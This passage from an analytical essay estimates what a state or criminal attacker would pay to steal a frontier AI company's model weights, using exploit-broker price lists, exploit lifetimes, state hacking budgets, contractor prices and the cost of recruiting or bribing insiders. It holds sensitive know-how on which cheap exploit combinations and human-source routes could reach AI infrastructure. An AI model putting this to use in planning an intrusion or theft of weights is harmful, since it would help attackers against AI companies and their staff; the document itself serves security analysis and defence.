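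Brokers also take a commission out of the sale price. Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, disclosed a commission of 17% from companies and 15% from governments, and that another well-known broker, who goes by the grugq, took about 15%.

The prices above are what researchers receive, not what an attacker would pay a broker. Crowdfense lists the prices at which it buys, and it has to charge its customers more to make a profit. DeSombre Bernsen finds that middlemen with government connections push up costs for the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Hacking Team reached the same view of VUPEN and went to a conference in Singapore to meet researchers directly, which is how it found Ching. Sellers may therefore get less than the list price, while the final customer may pay more. Of the sales described here, only the FBI's shows what a government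 paid for its own use.

A chain also costs money to maintain after the purchase, because any software update can break part of it. Dowd pointed out that a chain which once needed perhaps three working parts may now need five, and that it is useless if one is missing. Ellis gives the hypothetical case of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. At that rate, maintenance would equal the purchase price after 35 months.

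### Phones are the wrong yardstick for a laboratory

Phone chains are expensive partly because governments want to watch individuals, whose phones hold their messages, location and contacts. Someone trying to steal model weights wants to reach servers. Crowdfense also buys exploits for servers, and for the equipment between them and the internet, at much lower prices than it pays for phone chains. TrendAI collected these list prices in early 2026.

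| Target | What the exploit does | Crowdfense list price |
|---|---|---|
| Apache and Microsoft IIS web servers | Runs the attacker's code on the server | $500,000 |
| VMware ESXi and Microsoft Hyper-V | Breaks out of a virtual machine into the computer that hosts it | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange, SharePoint and SAP | Runs code on a company's email, document or business server | $250,000 |
| Linux and Windows | Gives an intruder who is already inside higher permissions | $100,000 |
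| Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix, SonicWall and Sophos equipment | Runs code on a firewall, router or remote-access gateway | $100,000 |
| Juniper equipment | Same | $75,000 |
| D-Link, TP-Link, Netgear and Ubiquiti equipment | Same, mostly on home and small-office devices | $50,000 |

The devices in the last three rows sit at the network edge, where a company's network meets the internet. An exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet device lists at $100,000. A zero-click iPhone chain lists at 50 to 70 times as much, and a full chain against Chrome on a desktop computer, a more likely way into an engineer's workstation, lists at 15 times as much. Yet one edge device may let an attacker into a whole organization. TrendAI cites Ivanti Connect Secure, a remote-access product with about 33,000 installations, mostly in companies and governments. It often connects directly to the directory of staff accounts, and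 attackers have targeted it in four major campaigns within 18 months.

TrendAI concludes that edge exploits are "significantly underpriced" for the access they provide, and that state-sponsored spies favor them for this reason. The list prices are clearly low, but the claim of underpricing is more doubtful. Edge exploits may be cheap because they are easy to find, in which case the low prices reflect ample supply in a normally working market.

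TrendAI's second argument rests on Pwn2Own, a contest in which its Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for exploits and passes the flaws to the manufacturers to fix. TrendAI calculates that Crowdfense pays 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone chain but only two to five times the prize for a small-office router. However, the router prizes start at $3,000, and Crowdfense's router price of $50,000 is about 17 times that. The contests didn't cover business firewalls, the devices that would matter most to a company.

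TrendAI's survey lists no price for exploits against the large cloud providers' own services. The closest entry is $500,000 for escaping a virtual machine, which is relevant because cloud providers use virtual machines to keep customers apart. One plausible reason for the gap is that a provider can fix its own service everywhere at once, without waiting for customers to install anything, which makes an exploit for it a risky purchase. The survey also has no price for exploits against the software that trains and runs AI models, or against the drivers for the chips underneath. If that software is as weak as Sella Nevo of RAND said in 2024, exploits for it might be cheaper than anything in the table. An attacker would probably have to find or commission them, though, because a broker is unlikely to stock exploits with so few buyers.

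Multimillion-dollar prices for phone exploits are a poor basis for arguing that exploits must cost more than a bribe. One exploit for an edge device, one to gain higher permissions on Linux and one to escape a virtual machine have a combined list price of $700,000, between a seventh and a tenth of the price of a zero-click iPhone chain. This is a rough comparison, because that combination might not work against any real laboratory, and many would require more steps or different ones. The total also excludes the cost of the people who would run the operation and of everything needed to copy the weights out unnoticed.

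Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a zero-day. In one of the Ivanti campaigns, intruders began exploiting a flaw in mid-March 2025 that Ivanti had fixed on February 11, and they succeeded against customers who hadn't installed the update. An AI company that updates its edge devices within days forces attackers to use zero-days, which cost more.

### How long an exploit lasts

An exploit's price is easier to judge if you know how long the exploit will work. The usual baseline is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study of about 200 zero-days. Ellis cites its findings that a flaw typically stayed unknown to the public for around 6.9 years and that the chance of someone else finding the same flaw was about 5.7% a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within 6.9 years is about one in three.

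Chains are more fragile than single exploits because they fail if any link fails. If each flaw independently has a 5.7% chance of rediscovery in a year, a chain of three has about a 16% chance of losing at least one link to rediscovery, and a chain of five about 25%. Owners can sometimes replace a lost link, which is one reason maintenance costs so much.

By RAND's 2017 figures, a buyer could expect to use a good exploit for years and spread its price over many operations. The exploits Hacking Team had bought earlier varied widely in how long they lasted. One of Toropov's Flash exploits lasted less than a month after the sale, while another was still unknown to Adobe a year and a half later, when the leak exposed it. Ellis thinks the RAND figures almost certainly overstate how long an exploit lasts in 2026, partly because AI helps software makers find flaws sooner. DeSombre Bernsen reports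 that zero-day exploitation is becoming more difficult and expensive. If both are right, a buyer today pays more for a chain than for its 2017 equivalent and has less time to use it.

However, an exploit remains useful against some targets after a fix is released. DeSombre Bernsen describes how China gets more out of its exploits by continuing to use them after the flaws are public. Ellis cites the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, when one Chinese group used a flaw before Microsoft knew of it and several others began using it within a day of the fix. A state with many teams and targets therefore gets a second round of intrusions for the same purchase price, against organizations that are slow to update.

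## What states spend on hacking, and what one more intrusion costs

A state that reuses its exploits pays much less for each intrusion than broker prices suggest. The difference depends on its total spending on hacking and how many intrusions that buys. Governments rarely publish either number, and people often misread the few figures that are public.

### State budgets

The most detailed figures are for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. NSA's *Computer Network Operations GENIE*, part of the classified budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, describes a project to break into foreign computers and networks. The figures below for US military cyber operations in 2020, North Korea and China come from RAND. MeriTalk provides the 2027 total for the US military, and its *From Golden Dome to Drones* provides the figure for Cyber Command,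 which runs the military's cyber operations.

| Item | Amount | Year | What it includes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, additional purchases of software flaws | $25.1 million | 2013 request | An increase on an undisclosed base | Leaked |
| NSA, GENIE project | $651.7 million | 2013 request | Staff, tools and infrastructure for breaking into foreign systems | Leaked |
| US military, cyber operations | At least $3.7 billion | 2020 | Operations, with a further $2.6 billion for training | Official request, through the press |
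| US military, all cyberspace activities | Nearly $20.5 billion | 2027 request | Protection of its own networks, operations and research | Official |
| US Cyber Command | About $2.1 billion | 2027 request | $1.7 billion of it for research and development | Official |
| North Korea, cyber operations | $400 million to $800 million | 2015 | 10% to 20% of the military budget | Inferred from a defector's account |
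| China | No budget figure; more than 175,000 hackers | 2023 | Workforce | Inferred from remarks by the FBI director |

The $25.1 million, the most quoted of these figures, was for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities", according to the leaked document. The NSA was evidently buying some already, and the document doesn't give its total spending on them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of reported prices, treats the $25.1 million as the NSA's whole annual budget for buying flaws and estimates that it paid for 100 to 600 exploits a year. The NSA itself found most of the flaws it used, according to Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries* (2013).

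The added purchases came to less than 4% of the GENIE budget. The rest of the spending included contractors, infrastructure, equipment and implants (hidden software or hardware that keeps an intruder's access open). The project also had 1,231 civilian and 639 military posts.

RAND writes that the Pentagon allocated the $3.7 billion, but its source is a March 2019 news article about a budget request. The $20.5 billion requested for 2027 is more than five times as much, but it covers more than hacking, so spending on hacking has not necessarily grown that much. Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* divides the Pentagon's cyberspace total, $14.5 billion in the 2025 request, into cybersecurity, cyberspace operations, and research and development. Much of the cybersecurity money pays for protecting the military's own information. The total rose by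 about a third in one year, from $15.1 billion in 2026 to the $20.5 billion requested for 2027. MeriTalk's earlier article on the 2027 request, however, gives $11.3 billion for cyber-related activities, presumably on a narrower definition.

The figures for North Korea and China are much weaker. The North Korean figure comes from one defector's 2015 interview with the BBC. The Chinese figure comes from FBI director Christopher Wray's testimony to a committee that decides the FBI's funding, so he had a reason to stress the size of the threat. But even if the North Korean estimate is ten times too high, the country could still afford a few exploit chains at $5 million each. For a state with a hacking program, the price of an exploit chain seldom rules out an operation.

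### What the next operation costs

RAND's objection to pricing an attack by its exploit depends on the difference between one-time and per-operation costs. A state pays once for the exploit, the implants, the servers that control them and the training of its staff. It pays each time for work specific to the target, such as studying the network, moving around it unnoticed and copying out the data. The marginal cost of an operation is the cost of this target-specific work. The average cost also includes the one-time spending divided by the number of operations.

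If a state spends $5 million on an exploit chain and each operation needs $300,000 of target-specific work, a single operation costs $5.3 million. Using the chain twenty times lowers the average cost to $550,000 per operation, of which $250,000 is for the chain. The twentieth operation adds only $300,000, as long as the chain still works, because the state has already spent the $5 million. Over all twenty operations, the target-specific work costs $6 million, more than the chain itself.

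Spyware prices follow this pattern. *Confirmed Historical Prices* includes a 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus phone spyware. A customer paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, which comes to $115,000 per phone. Each additional phone cost $15,000 if the customer added ten, or $8,000 if the customer added a hundred. NSO's own costs were presumably lower than its prices. But an AI company's network isn't a standard target like a phone.

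The budget for GENIE, an NSA hacking project, gives a rough estimate of what a state spends on each intrusion. The NSA aimed to have 9,000 to 10,000 "active accesses" in 2013, which works out at $65,000 to $72,000 each. The budget was due to grow by only $15.6 million while the number of accesses grew by 12%, or about 1,000, which suggests that each additional access cost about $15,000, less than a quarter of the average. The NSA usually broke into systems remotely with tools, implants and infrastructure it already had, partly to save money.

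This calculation is crude. The numbers were targets, and some of the growth probably came from money the NSA had spent earlier. The budget also seems to leave out the pay of the project's military staff. Most importantly, an access might be a single router of little interest. Counting only the 750 to 800 accesses the NSA expected to cite in its intelligence reports raises the average to more than $800,000. Stealing a frontier model's weights would be closer to one of those accesses than to a router of little interest.

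The Japan Times' *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013) describes GENIE and also reports that US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011. It does not present that figure as a count of GENIE's operations, so dividing GENIE's budget by 231 would not give the program's cost per operation.

### Where the savings run out

Each use of a chain gives defenders another chance to find it. If every operation has a 5% chance of exposing the chain, the chain has about a 36% chance of surviving all twenty. On average the state would get about 13 uses out of it, which raises the chain's cost per operation from $250,000 to roughly $390,000.

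A bigger problem for someone who wants model weights may be that part of the chain works against only one target. Suppose $4 million of the $5 million buys exploits for widely used products, and the other $1 million goes on finding a flaw in software that one AI company wrote for its own use. Spread over twenty operations, the general exploits cost $200,000 each time. The flaw in the company's software is useful only in the operation against that company, so the exploits for that operation cost $1.2 million, nearly five times the $250,000 for a fully reusable chain.

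*The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, similarly argues that American operations against China require getting into each network, reaching a useful place in it and staying there long enough to prepare something tailored to that system. Cyber Command's budget covers both the access and the tailoring. HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support* describes one budget line for cyber weapons and tools and another for tools against hard targets. It also says the command wants to centralize the development of payloads, the code an attacker runs on a system after an exploit has opened the way in.

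Skilled people are scarce as well. According to Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, Katie Sutton, said in September 2026 that it received far more requests for cyber operations than its forces could carry out. When everyone is busy, a state that wants one more intrusion has to give up another operation, which may be worth far more than the wages involved. That gives some protection to organizations that states find only mildly interesting, but little to a frontier AI company, whose weights would probably rank high on any list of targets. The Pentagon hopes AI will help with the shortage. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) puts Cyber Command's request for AI in cyber operations at $138 million, which implies about $5 million the year before.

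### What finished intrusions have sold for

The contract price of a finished intrusion covers exploits, labor and everything else, so there is no need to estimate one intrusion's share of a larger budget. The best-known examples come from i-Soon, a hacking contractor in Chengdu, China, whose internal documents leaked in 2024. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, i-Soon charged $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry and $10,000 to $75,000 for access to an email inbox.

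At those prices, i-Soon can't have bought a new exploit for every job, since an exploit for a Cisco firewall alone lists for nearly twice what i-Soon charged for the ministry. It presumably reused tools, got them cheaply or broke in without a zero-day. DeSombre Bernsen found that i-Soon's website listed more than 56 clients, from the national police ministry down to city police bureaus, so it could spread the cost of its tools over many customers. It also sold data stolen from its targets and turned to other firms for exploits it couldn't produce itself.

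These prices are a poor guide to what it would cost to break into a frontier AI company. The ministry was probably a much easier target, and emails and documents are tiny compared with model weights. The Chinese government also uses its position as the dominant buyer to hold prices down. Researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that it underpays its contractors and handles its most sensitive matters in-house. Stealing an American company's best model would surely count as sensitive, so the state might never hire a firm like i-Soon for it. The prices also don't show how many attempts failed.

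Still, the prices are so low that a state could afford hacking even after a very large correction. If breaking into an AI company cost 100 times as much as breaking into the Vietnamese ministry, it would cost $5.5 million, well under the $10 million limit of RAND's OC4 class. The factor of 100 is only a guess, but the cost would exceed that limit only if the factor were above 180.

### How the United States and China get exploits

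i-Soon's prices may be low partly because exploits cost less in China. DeSombre Bernsen's study draws on about 30 interviews, mostly with people who make, buy or study exploits. They told her that an exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. They estimated that only a few hundred people in the world can consistently produce such exploits.

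The United States develops some exploits itself but increasingly buys them. Large defense contractors win the government's contracts and often pass the work to small firms or individual researchers, sometimes through several middlemen who each add a markup. A former official of the White House's cyber office said that a researcher who didn't know the going rate might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. That markup is far above the 15% to 17% commission that brokers have disclosed, perhaps because it combines several middlemen's shares.

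American rules and habits add to the cost. Many contracts require security clearances, which small firms struggle to get and foreigners generally can't. Buyers may insist on extra testing to confirm that an exploit works reliably and leaves no trace, and the software's maker may find and fix the flaw during that time. Officials from several agencies must also consider whether to tell the maker about each flaw the government buys. Some agencies refuse to let a supplier share their exploits with other parts of the government, so fewer agencies can share the purchase price.

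China requires companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, and regulators have punished at least one company that didn't comply. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it instead of to the regulators. The regulators responded by suspending a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months. The number of companies working with the vulnerability database run by China's main foreign intelligence service grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. The state also collects flaws from hacking contests. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that these practices together probably give China one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

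Specialists told DeSombre Bernsen that small elite Chinese teams use a zero-day first, and that the government lets less skilled groups use it once someone discovers it. Charrier and colleagues see signs of this sharing in how separate Chinese groups exploit the same flaws soon after the flaws become public. They linked Chinese espionage groups to at least ten zero-days in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. In one campaign that year, Chinese hackers targeted technology companies' own designs, possibly including source code, which could help them find more flaws.

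The evidence is thinner on China than on the United States. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, called the study's American half excellent because DeSombre Bernsen had interviewed people from the United States and its closest intelligence partners. She had no comparable access to Chinese officials and relied on outside specialists, leaks and published rules. But *Cyber menu 2025*, by Estonia's cybersecurity agency RIA, also concludes from leaked data that the Chinese state and private firms cooperate extensively. If that is roughly right, American market prices overstate what China pays for exploits, perhaps by a lot.

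### How often an intruder needs a zero-day

Many intrusions need no zero-day. DeSombre Bernsen says that zero-days are not the main way attackers break into systems and that the simplest methods are often the most effective. Attackers can, for example, send deceptive emails to staff or exploit a flaw for which the target hasn't installed the maker's fix. She compares a zero-day to an F-35 fighter jet and an exploit for a known flaw to a cheap commercial drone, which can't do everything the jet can but still delivers its payload.

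The share of intrusions that do begin with a zero-day is harder to estimate. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, but that is a count of flaws, and attackers may use one flaw once or hundreds of times. Extortionists exploited Oracle's business software weeks before a fix was available, then sent threatening emails to executives at numerous organizations. That campaign adds only one or two flaws to the count, however many companies it hit. TrendAI also refers to campaigns that used a single edge-device exploit against hundreds of victims.

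The counts are more useful for showing what states target with zero-days. Edge devices and security appliances made up just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups in 2025. Exploits for such devices are at the cheap end of the brokers' lists, so the zero-days states use are often not the multimillion-dollar ones.

Attackers also mix methods within one operation. In 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published an analysis of one hacker's computer. TrendAI, which thinks the hacker was probably aligned with China, reports that the machine held tools for exploiting Ivanti's remote-access devices and for deceiving South Korean targets. Much of the software was free and open-source, which TrendAI takes as a sign of limited resources. In the attacks on Ivanti's customers, one exploit was enough to get in through the device, and the intruders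 then stole passwords and login cookies to get further.

An attacker can try the cheap methods first and use a zero-day only if they fail. If the cheap methods have an even chance of working, the expected spending on exploits halves. For the three server-side exploits with a combined list price of $700,000, it falls to $350,000. The real saving is smaller, because a failed attempt to deceive an employee may alert the company.

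Cheap methods probably work less often against a frontier AI company than against most organizations. RAND's second security level calls for hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful, and its third calls for very frequent software updates. An extortion gang that meets these defenses can move on to an easier victim, but a state that wants one company's weights has to get past them. The price of a zero-day therefore matters more to that state than to most attackers.

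RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device, but someone has to plug it in. When the NSA couldn't get into a system remotely, it planned field operations to place hardware or software in or near the target, usually with help from other agencies. Hackers who can't get into an AI company's systems remotely may also have to pay for a human source.

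## What a human source costs in money and time

Much of the public evidence on what spies earn comes from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research center. Since the 1980s, it has kept a database of Americans who spied or tried to, drawn mainly from press reports, books and other open sources. The database includes people who were convicted and others against whom there was clear evidence, such as those who defected or died before trial. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes 209 of these people.

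### What Americans received for spying

By 2017, Herbig had payment figures for 50 Americans who began spying after 1990, and 68% of them had received nothing. The database's best-known finding, that 80% received no payment, comes from her earlier study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), which had figures for only 27 people, 22 of them unpaid. Secrecy News quoted the 80% figure at the time, along with the remark that apparently nobody who began after 2000 had received anything.

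| Payment | Began 1990–2007 (2008 study) | Began 1990–2015 (2017 study) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 34 |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | 2 | 4 |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 1 | 9 |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 2 | 3 |
| $1 million or more | 0 | 0 |
| Not known | 10 | 17 |

Between the two studies, the number of people known to have been either paid or unpaid grew by 23, of whom 11 were paid. The first study's 80% figure was therefore probably due largely to the small size of its group.

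Even the 68% figure makes spies look cheaper than they are, because many of the unpaid people never delivered anything. Across all periods, 94 people received nothing. The authorities stopped 46 of them before they could pass on any information, and another 24 acted out of conviction or loyalty to another country and didn't ask for money. In the post-1990 group, the authorities stopped 19 people before they passed anything on. If all 19 are among the 34 unpaid, then 31 of the people whose payment status is known delivered information, and about half of those 31 were paid. This group also includes people who leaked secrets to the press, whom no foreign service would have paid.

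Spies who were paid usually received little. Of the 16 paid spies in the post-1990 group, 13 got less than $100,000. Only four of the 209 people in the database made $1 million or more, and all four began spying before 1990. Herbig warned in 2008 that such figures are often unreliable, since some spies hide or lie about their income and the authorities prefer to be vague. She also didn't adjust them for inflation.

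Most of these people sold documents repeatedly, sometimes over many years. About half of the post-1990 group never got started or lasted less than a year, a third lasted one to five years, and 18% lasted longer. Someone stealing model weights might need to succeed only once, so a short career would matter less to the buyer. But the source would also have only one thing to sell and might want full payment at once.

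### Sums paid and sums promised

Payments vary widely from case to case. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) gives the figures for Ames, a CIA officer who sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources. The figures for Robert Hanssen come from the FBI's *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case* and from court papers. Kashin's *Despite Cheap Wigs, the CIA Are Big Spenders* (2013) gives the figures for two CIA operations, and Insight Monitor's *Covert Currency* covers several later American cases. Asia Times reported on Tarmo Kõuts, an Estonian scientist on a NATO research committee. The Justice Department's *Two Men Sentenced for Acting as Agents of the People’s Republic* (2026) records the $10,000 payment in California.

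| Source | Buyer | Date | Received | Promised, offered or asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | Soviet Union, then Russia | 1985–1994 | About $2.5 million | $900,000 set aside for him by May 1989 |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Soviet Union, then Russia | Arrested 2001 | More than $600,000 in cash and diamonds | At least $800,000 held for him in a Moscow bank |
| Brian Regan, US Air Force analyst | None found; he wrote to Iraq and Libya | Arrested 2001 | Nothing | Asked for $13 million |
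| Naji Sabri, Iraqi foreign minister | CIA | Before the 2003 invasion | $100,000 | None known |
| Russian security service officer | CIA | 2013 | Nothing known | $100,000 for a first meeting, then $1 million a year plus bonuses |
| Kevin Mallory, former CIA officer | China | Case of 2019 | $25,000 | None known |
| Ron Hansen, former military intelligence officer | China | Guilty plea 2019 | Up to $800,000 over several years | None known |
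| Tarmo Kõuts, NATO committee | China | Over two years | About €17,000, plus luxury travel | None known |
| US Navy engineer | FBI agents posing as a foreign buyer | 2021 | $100,000 | Hoped for $5 million |
| Unnamed recipient in California | China | January 2022 | About $10,000 | None known |
| Korbein Schultz, US Army sergeant | A contact believed to live in Hong Kong | Guilty plea 2024 | $42,000 | None known |

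Accounts of the same case can differ a lot. Kashin puts Ames's total at $4.6 million, while Asia Times puts it at $1.4 million. The Senate committee's figure is the safest to use because the committee drew on his plea agreement, FBI interviews with him and an investigation by the CIA's inspector general.

The largest sums were mostly never paid. Hanssen had more money waiting in Moscow than he had received, and he would have had to leave the United States to collect it. An intelligence service can make such promises at little expense, since it may never have to pay. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits, received only about a third of the money promised in his contracts.

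The CIA's alleged offer of $1 million a year is weak evidence of what the agency pays. The figure became public after Russia arrested Ryan Fogle, an American diplomat, and publicized the arrest to embarrass Washington. Kashin takes the offer as a sign that the CIA had become willing to spend heavily. If he is right, the offer shows what one service would pay for one kind of officer in a hostile capital, where finding anyone is very hard.

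Payments also depend on the buyer's habits. The KGB once paid only $3,000 for the technical manual of an American spy satellite. The Moscow Times' *The Spy Plot Thickens* reports that in November 1983 the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told officers to make "bolder use of material incentives", and attributes Ames's high earnings from 1985 partly to this change. The satellite manual was surely worth far more than $3,000 to the Soviet Union, so a low payment is poor evidence that a secret had little value or that the next seller would accept as little.

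Insight Monitor gives an average of around $480,000 for espionage cases involving payment, but at most three of the 50 Americans in the post-1990 group received that much. This average excludes unpaid spies, and a few very large payments can raise it far above what a typical spy gets.

Later cases confirm that paid spying continues, although a reader of the 2008 study would have expected it to be disappearing. In November 2026, a US Army sergeant, Jian Zhao, admitted conspiring to pass defense information to China, as Seck reported in *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China* (2026).

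Payments are low partly because sudden wealth gets spies noticed. Asia Times repeated a retired European intelligence officer's remark to reporters that a source should get enough cash to feel important but never enough to look suspicious or to stop spying. Ames paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000, but the CIA took years to act on it.

### Criminal offers to company staff

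Criminals also try to bribe employees, and some have offered more than states pay. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malware on the company's network, but the employee reported him. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support agents outside the United States to copy customers' data. Later that year the security company CrowdStrike confirmed that it had fired an employee for sharing pictures of internal screens with hackers, who said they had agreed to pay $25,000.

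The $1 million offer failed, while much smaller sums apparently bought something at the other two companies. The three cases suggest that the size of an offer matters less than who receives it, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and companies have good reason to publicize an employee who refused.

None of these insiders had to steal anything as large as a frontier model's weights. The Tesla plan combined the two routes, because the employee was supposed to let the hackers in and they would have done the rest. An attacker who works that way pays for both the bribe and the hacking.

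### The costs behind a small payment

Paying a human source may be a small part of what it takes to run one. A retired CIA officer quoted by Asia Times said the problem is usually "the hassle of running the agent", not the money.

The $10,000 payment in California was modest, but delivering it took officers of China's Ministry of State Security, two agents and local helpers. According to the Justice Department, Liren Lai recruited Yuance Chen to work for the ministry and at first passed messages between him and its officers. While both men were in China, they arranged for people in the United States to leave the cash in a locker at a recreation center. Lai and Chen also did other work for the ministry, including helping with attempts to recruit US military staff, so only part of their cost to the ministry should be counted toward this payment.

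Finding and vetting a source takes much longer than paying them. Müller-Enbergs (2023), in *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work*, studied the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, and found that its checks on a candidate usually took a year or more. Its foreign branch tightly controlled cash. A project manager could approve up to 1,000 West German marks and the head of the branch up to 10,000, with higher limits for some expenses.

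Placing a source can take a decade. *Spies* (2024), a Hoover Institution talk by the economist Milan Quentel on research in progress, describes how the Stasi recruited Rainer Rupp as a student in 1967, then paid and trained him for seven years while he supplied nothing. He reached NATO headquarters ten years after his recruitment and became one of East Germany's most valuable sources.

That kind of patience makes more sense against a permanent institution like NATO than against an AI company, because nobody in 2026 can know which company will have the best model in 2036, or whether a student recruited today would be allowed near its weights. Quentel's results are consistent with this. Compared with other spies of the same type, political spies recruited as students supplied about 32% more information, and of better quality, while economic spies recruited as students supplied worse information.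 He suggested that a service can't easily predict whether a young recruit at a technology company will end up in a useful job.

Intelligence officers can spend years handling a source who never gets near a valuable secret. Thomas Pauken, an American journalist who lived in China, worked under the direction of Chinese officials for at least seven years, according to court documents described in Magnier's *US citizen and journalist charged with acting as Chinese agent* (2026). An American court sentenced him to two years in prison in September 2026, according to the Justice Department's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026).

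Intelligence services don't publish what it costs to employ a case officer, the person who recruits and runs sources, or how many approaches fail. Ames was a trained case officer, so his salary is a starting point for an estimate. He earned just under $70,000 in the early 1990s, or roughly $150,000 in 2026 money. Suppose that travel, cover and support staff double that to $300,000 a year, that an officer spends three months on each candidate, and that running a source then takes half an officer's time for two years. The total cost per source then depends mostly on what share of candidates agree.

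| Cost | If one candidate in ten agrees | If one candidate in forty agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' time on all candidates | $750,000 | $3 million |
| Running the source for two years | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Payment to the source | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1.15 million | $3.4 million |

Apart from the salary, these inputs are guesses, and Chinese or Russian officers probably cost less than American ones. The calculation also leaves out what happens when a candidate reports the approach. But it shows that the bribe alone is a poor measure of the total cost. Doubling the payment to $200,000 would raise the first total by less than 9%, while it would almost triple if the success rate fell from one in ten to one in forty. A frontier AI company may have only a few dozen people with suitable access, so an attacker who needs to try forty candidates might run out.

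A state that already employs the officers mainly gives up the other work they would have done in that time. A criminal group would have to find trained officers or do without them.

Espionage can still bring a state far more than it costs. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy think tank, cited research by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson that put the cost of East Germany's industrial espionage program at €11 million and its benefits at about €5.8 billion, more than 500 times as much. If officers' salaries and other overheads made the true cost ten times higher, the return would still be more than 50 to one. However, this was the return on a whole network of sources, many of whom supplied little of value, so an attacker could not necessarily have obtained one chosen secret at a similar price.

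### Volunteers

An attacker avoids most of the cost of searching when a source volunteers. Hanssen, one of the KGB's best sources ever, offered his services, so the KGB spent nothing on finding him and then had to do little more than pay him and collect his documents. But he set the rules himself, which left the KGB little control over what he did. His Soviet handler later said the service never learned who he was.

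Many known spies volunteered. In Herbig's post-1990 group, 39 people volunteered and 27 were recruited. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of the 27, and foreign intelligence services directly recruited the other 16, about a quarter of the whole group. Most stories of cheap spies are therefore about people who volunteered or followed someone they knew.

The database allows a rough estimate of how long an attacker would wait for a volunteer at a particular company. The 39 volunteers appeared over 26 years, or about 1.5 a year, in a country where roughly four million people held security clearances toward the end of that period. If employees of an AI company volunteered at the same rate, a company with 5,000 staff would produce one about every 500 years. Even if ten times as many volunteers escaped notice, the wait would be about 50 years, and the volunteer might not have access to the weights.

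This probably understates the chance of a volunteer. AI companies don't screen their staff the way governments screen people with clearances, and the database leaves out most ordinary thefts of trade secrets, in which an employee takes files to a competitor or a new business. A famous and valuable model may also attract more would-be sellers than a typical government secret. But the rate would have to be hundreds of times higher for an attacker to expect a volunteer within a year or two.

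A state can improve its chances by accepting volunteers from any of several companies, if it doesn't much mind whose model it gets. Volunteers can also find a state more easily than a criminal group. Among post-1990 spies whose way of starting is known, about a quarter began by contacting a foreign embassy. The state does have to work out whether each volunteer is genuine or a trap.

### Spies who were never caught

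PERSEREC's figures cover only people the authorities found out about, and those who escaped may have been different. The figures could be too high, because large payments attract attention, or too low, because the authorities catch many clumsy beginners before they earn anything.

The Stasi's files are a rare record of spies' motives from the service that recruited them. In December 1988 its foreign branch recorded that 60% of its sources in West Germany and West Berlin had agreed to help out of political conviction, 27% for material reasons, 7% out of affection for their contact and less than 1% under threat. West German officials, who knew only about spies they had exposed, attributed 43% of cases to threats, 34% to personal gain and only 14% to ideology in figures from 1960. Their figures from 1965 put threats at 70%.

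Müller-Enbergs points out that exposed spies had a reason to claim that someone had forced them to spy, since it might earn them a lighter sentence. This incentive can't explain the whole difference, because the Stasi used compromising material more in the 1950s and 1960s than later. Its officers also preferred to record political conviction as the motive, which made their work look better. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that convicted spies have the same motives as spies in general.

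Quentel and his colleagues used a larger set of Stasi records, which covers about 8,000 spies, including those never caught, and 365,000 pieces of information. They found that the top 5% of spies provided around 60% to 70% of the high-value information. If that holds elsewhere, the average cost per source is a poor guide to the price of a very good one. The Stasi paid more to spies who supplied its most valuable material, and one who worked for the US Army in West Berlin earned three times his army pay from spying.

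These records are an imperfect guide to AI companies. The Stasi could probably recruit in West Germany more cheaply than a foreign service could in San Francisco, because East Germans shared a language and often family ties with their targets.

### Would such sums work at an AI company?

Unlike nearly all of the people in these records, many engineers at frontier AI companies earn more than ordinary salaries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Employees who hold shares may have even more to lose, and Anthropic's staff have been able to look up the value of theirs since the company listed on the stock market.

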